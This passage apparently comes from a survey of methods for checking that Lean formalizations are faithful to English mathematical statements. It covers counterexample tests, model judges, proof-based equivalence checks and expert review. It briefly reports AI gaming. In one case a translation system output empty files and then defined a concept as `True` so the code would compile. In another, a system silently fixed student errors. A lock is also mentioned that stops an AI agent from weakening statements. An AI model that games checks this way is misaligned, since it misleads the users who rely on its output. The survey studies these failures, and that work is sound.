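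*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In twelve cases the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose so that the dimensions of two matrices no longer matched, and the system had corrected it so that the step would compile.

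A translation system that is only required to produce code that compiles may translate nothing. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that all five formalizations from its system's first run were empty files. The developers then required at least one real declaration, and the system defined "congruent number", a notion from number theory, as `True`. When they told it not to trivialize definitions, it wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem.

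### Mechanical checks

A statement that compiles can still be false or vacuous, and Lean can often show this. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tests every statement for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses, as the benchmark audits did. The tool also drops each hypothesis in turn to see whether the theorem still holds. In one example, the claim is that n − m + m = n for natural numbers with m ≤ n. Without the hypothesis m ≤ n, random testing finds the counterexample n = 0 and m = 1, where Lean computes 0 − 1 + 1 as 1, so the hypothesis is needed. If the theorem had still held, a reviewer could have asked why the hypothesis was there.

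They tried these tests on 1,527 statements already labelled as faithful or unfaithful, most of them machine translations of textbook exercises. When only counterexamples and contradictions counted as defects, the tests flagged 47 statements as unfaithful. Two of those had been labelled faithful, but the labels are probably wrong, because both formal statements are false at n = 0. When an unnecessary hypothesis also counted as a defect, the tests flagged 85 statements, ten of them wrongly.

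A flag from these tests is therefore good evidence of a fault, but passing them is only weak evidence that a statement is faithful. More than 900 of the statements were unfaithful, and the tests caught only 5% to 8% of them. Most of the rest were true, consistent statements about the wrong thing, which nobody can detect from the Lean code alone.

Warnings about undefined values cover more statements, but many are false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried to reduce these by using a language model to check whether the code around each warning contained the necessary condition in some other form. On ProverBench, this cut the number of warnings from 427 to 277, and the team reports that the filter kept every confirmed defect. On the 55 warnings they had labelled by hand, however, even the most accurate model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, kept only 86% of the valid ones. A filter like this can therefore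 lose real defects, though it is cheap to run, since that test cost nine cents.

### Model judges

A checker must also read the English original to catch a Lean statement that is true but differs in meaning. Language models can do this, and *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) used two common procedures. In direct judgment, a model compares the textbook's sentence with the Lean statement and judges whether each implies the other. In back-translation, one model translates the Lean statement into English without seeing the original, and a judge compares the two English versions.

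Ospanov and colleagues compared model judges with people on two translators' versions of the miniF2F test problems. The table shows the share of problems for which each accepted a translation.

| Translator | Attempts per problem | Accepted by a model | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |

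The judge, which used back-translation, was far too lenient about Herald with 128 attempts, but with a single attempt the model was stricter than people about both translators. This is probably because one accepted attempt out of 128 is enough to count as a success. A judge that wrongly accepts only 3% of bad translations would accept at least one of 128 independent bad ones 98% of the time. Using a judge to pick from many translations therefore also selects for the judge's mistakes.

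Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of 92 labelled problems and asked it about six types of error in each, for a total of 552 questions. Its recall, the share of real errors it reported, was 0.91, so it missed about one in eleven. Its precision, the share of its reports that were right, was 0.24, so about three in four reports were false alarms. The scoring is a little harsh, because a real defect reported under the wrong type counts as a false alarm. GPT-5.2 did best on wrong definitions and worst on errors in the English problem itself.

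In *CriticLean*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked judges for one verdict on each of 500 pairs of English and Lean statements, half of them correct. They also trained their own judges by reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that matched the experts' labels.

| Judge | Correct statements accepted | Wrong statements caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 82.8% |
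| Qwen3-32B | 96.0% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 88.4% | 85.6% |

Training made Qwen3-32B more likely to judge a statement wrong, but raised its overall accuracy only slightly, from 85.6% to 87.0%. Fifty of the 250 wrong statements did not compile, and the benchmark includes the compiler's messages for them, so the judges probably caught a smaller share of the wrong statements that did compile than of all 250.

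A judge can also check a statement piece by piece. In *Mathesis*, Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe LeanScorer, which splits a problem into its conditions and conclusion. A model grades how well the Lean version matches each part, and LeanScorer combines the grades into one score. This should help catch errors like one they found in a translated problem about a sequence, where the Lean version included the desired conclusion among its assumptions. On their own labelled data, LeanScorer reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.92, seven points higher than a single overall verdict and 27 points higher than back-translation.

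LeanScorer did less well when Zhang and colleagues ran a public version on 59 translations by Aristotle, agreeing with the majority of three human reviewers on 45. Their own, simpler rule accepts a translation if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade it at least 9 out of 10. That rule agreed with the majority on 54. The reviewers confirmed 44 of its 46 acceptances but only 10 of its 13 rejections, so it erred towards strictness.

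Strictness becomes a problem as translators improve. Zhang and colleagues later gave the 227 textbook statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt each and no tools. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83.3% of each model's translations, compared with 20.7% of its own single-attempt translations. It rejected 54 of the newer models' translations that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these 54, found translation errors in only four, and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2. Claude was reviewing some of its own work, and the same procedure had missed about one error in six in a test against human labels. But in nine cases the evidence doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion, because Lean proved that two translations of the same statement were equivalent although GPT-5.2 had graded them differently.

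This can happen even if the judge has not become worse. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of a translator's output is bad, 79% of the judge's rejections are right, but if only 1% is bad, just 8% are right. A judge's precision on last year's translators is therefore a poor guide to its precision on this year's.

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer judges can also locate the errors. Eight models received 460 pairs of statements, along with the relevant definitions and conventions from the source, and had to match phrases of English with pieces of Lean and mark each match as faithful or not. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 93.1% on overall verdicts, the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful statements. But it found every defect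 in only 34.3% of the unfaithful statements, and in 4.5% of those with two or more, so fixing only what it reported would usually leave the statement wrong.

The models also seldom detected when they lacked information. Sheldon Axler states early in his linear algebra textbook that the letter F stands for either the real or the complex numbers. A reader given only a theorem that uses F cannot tell whether a Lean version about complex spaces is faithful. When Feng, Mao and colleagues withheld context of this kind, Astra labelled only 28.2% of the undecidable cases as undecidable. It usually assumed one reading and gave a definite verdict, although it judged both readings correctly 96.9% of the time once they were spelled out.

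### Checks by proof

Lean can compare two formal statements, but not with the English. If two people translate a problem separately and Lean proves that each version implies the other, it is unlikely that one of them made a slip.

The comparison needs a restriction, because any two proved theorems imply each other. For example, one can show that Fermat's Last Theorem implies 2 + 2 = 4 by ignoring the theorem and proving that 2 + 2 = 4. An equivalence is informative only if the proof has to use the other statement. Zhang and colleagues adapted BEq, an automatic test that checks for this. It confirmed 113 of 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted and left the other 70 undecided, nearly always because its search for a proof is limited. A failure to confirm is therefore only weak evidence of an error.

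Another approach, proposed in *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026), tests a formal statement by its consequences. A model writes claims that should follow from the English sentence and others that should not, and Lean tries to derive each of them from the formal statement. On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs with controlled errors, the method caught 89.6% of the unfaithful statements, compared with 63.3% for a model judge, and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. The paper defines faithfulness as provable equivalence with an acceptable translation, but by that definition any proved theorem would be a faithful translation of any other. In practice the method avoids this problem only because Lean has at most 30 seconds for each derivation, which is too little to prove most theorems from scratch.

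In *SHADOWBENCH*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepare the consequences in advance. If the intended theorem says that A implies both B and C, its "shadows" are the two theorems "A implies B" and "A implies C". A translation passes if each shadow follows from it and it follows from the shadows together. One that leaves out C fails because the second shadow doesn't follow from it, and one that adds a conclusion D fails because D doesn't follow from the shadows. Here the proofs are fixed beforehand and usually very short, so a translation can hardly pass through an unrelated proof.

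Among translations that compiled, this test matched the experts' judgments 98.8% of the time, compared with 78.5% for a panel of three language models and 80.6% for an extended version of BEq. The experts accepted only 17.8% of the translations, so a rule that rejected everything would have scored 82.2%, higher than both the panel and the extended BEq.

Preparing the shadows takes about 10 minutes per problem, most of it automated, but it requires a reference formal statement that experts have already checked. Han and colleagues withdrew one topology problem because its reference statement was wrong. The test applies the experts' judgment to new translations, so it also carries over any mistakes in that judgment.

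Proof checks also fail when both versions share a misunderstanding. Suppose two people who believe that 1 is a prime number each write a definition:

```
def PrimeA (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  0 < p ∧ ∀ d, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p

def PrimeB (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  0 < p ∧ ∀ a b, a * b = p → a = 1 ∨ b = 1
```

Two definitions of a prime number p can both include 1 by mistake. One says that p has no divisors except 1 and itself, and the other says that p is not a product of two numbers unless one of them is 1. Lean can prove that the definitions agree for every p. They also pass simple tests, since 2, 3, 5 and 7 come out as prime and 4, 6 and 9 do not. Lean can even prove that every number above 1 has a prime factor, although the theorem is now trivial because 1 divides everything. Testing whether 1 is prime would reveal the mistake, but people who think 1 is prime have no reason to test it. Trying to prove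 that factorization into primes is unique would also reveal it, since 6 is both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3.

Language models trained on much the same text may share misunderstandings. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, but they warn against treating this agreement as independent confirmation.

### Expert review

Che and colleagues' tool shows reviewers the English statement next to the Lean statement, which it divides into variables, hypotheses and conclusion. For each hypothesis, reviewers ask whether it expresses something in the English and whether the theorem needs it. They also have to understand the definitions that the Lean statement uses, but they don't need to read the proof.

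Experts disagree fairly often about whether a formal translation is faithful. One textbook statement in Zhang and colleagues' collection says that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean translation looks correct, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions without containing the identity, so the formal statement is false. Three reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10.

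In the Aristotle sample, any two reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the translations. On a harder set of translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, they agreed on 70% to 75%. Lean also showed that the majority of reviewers had accepted at least three unfaithful statements, including one that is false because the translator dropped the hypothesis a ≤ b. A judge that always matched the majority would have made the same mistakes.

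More thorough review takes longer. Zheng and colleagues' estimate for miniF2F comes to seven or eight minutes per contest problem. For Feng, Mao and colleagues' benchmark, four specialists spent about eight person-months matching phrases in detail, probably two to three hours per example. Most of that work went beyond a yes-or-no verdict, because the specialists also had to find and record the context that settled what each statement meant.

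An approval can also go out of date when a definition used in the theorem changes, even if the theorem's text does not. Che and colleagues simulated 12,898 approvals of Mathlib theorems and followed them through 229 pairs of successive file versions. By their criterion, 118 approvals needed another look, and in 78 of those the theorem's wording had not changed. Their tool finds these cases by storing a fingerprint of each approved statement and of every project definition it depends on. It can also lock a statement so that an AI agent cannot alter it to make it easier to prove. In 344 test runs, no change to a locked statement got through.

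Readers and provers also keep finding mistakes in public collections of conjectures after publication, as they did with several Erdős problems. Maintainers can then correct the statement or, if the source is ambiguous, list each reading separately. This slower form of review works best for problems that people care about, since an error in an obscure conjecture that nobody tries to prove could remain for years.

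### How far statement checking can be automated

An optimist could argue that the problem is small and shrinking. Statements are short compared with proofs, and many experts will have read a famous one, such as the Riemann hypothesis, before anyone proves it. Provers expose bad statements by disproving them or by proving them too easily. Translation is also improving quickly. In one attempt, GPT-6 Astra produced acceptable versions of about four times as many textbook statements as GPT-5.2.

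Provers give limited help in checking whether a formal statement is faithful to the intended one. Che and colleagues' tests, which used random search and nine standard tactics, caught few of the unfaithful statements. A strong prover would catch more, but it cannot disprove a true statement about the wrong thing. If that statement is about as hard to prove as the intended one, nobody will find the proof suspicious.

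One objection is that the hard cases are new definitions and specifications, and that judging them takes as much knowledge as working in the subject. Results on harder material support this. Han and colleagues found that 94% of Claude Opus 4.6's compiling translations of ProofNet's textbook exercises were faithful, excluding exercises with known faults in the reference statement. Their own benchmark has longer problems at postgraduate and research level, many of which need extra definitions. The best system on that benchmark, which used the newer Claude Opus 4.8 with search tools, produced 110 translations that compiled, and only 20 passed. ProofNet has been public since 2023, so the models may have seen some of its answers, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The eight models that Feng, Mao and colleagues tested as judges also struggled with this kind of material, overlooking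 about three quarters of the defects that involved a definition or convention outside the statement.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the optimist's best examples use definitions that many people already rely on, and the pessimist's do not. When a theorem uses Mathlib's established vocabulary, a specialist can often check the statement in minutes, with a counterexample search and a good model judge to catch mistakes. For a new theory or a program's specification, the checker has to know what the definitions are for, but need not be human. A model that understood algebraic geometry as well as Kevin Buzzard could presumably judge a definition of the moduli space of curves as well as he could. It would still have to find out which of several reasonable theorems its user wanted, and the tests with missing context suggest that current models usually guess when they should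 ask.
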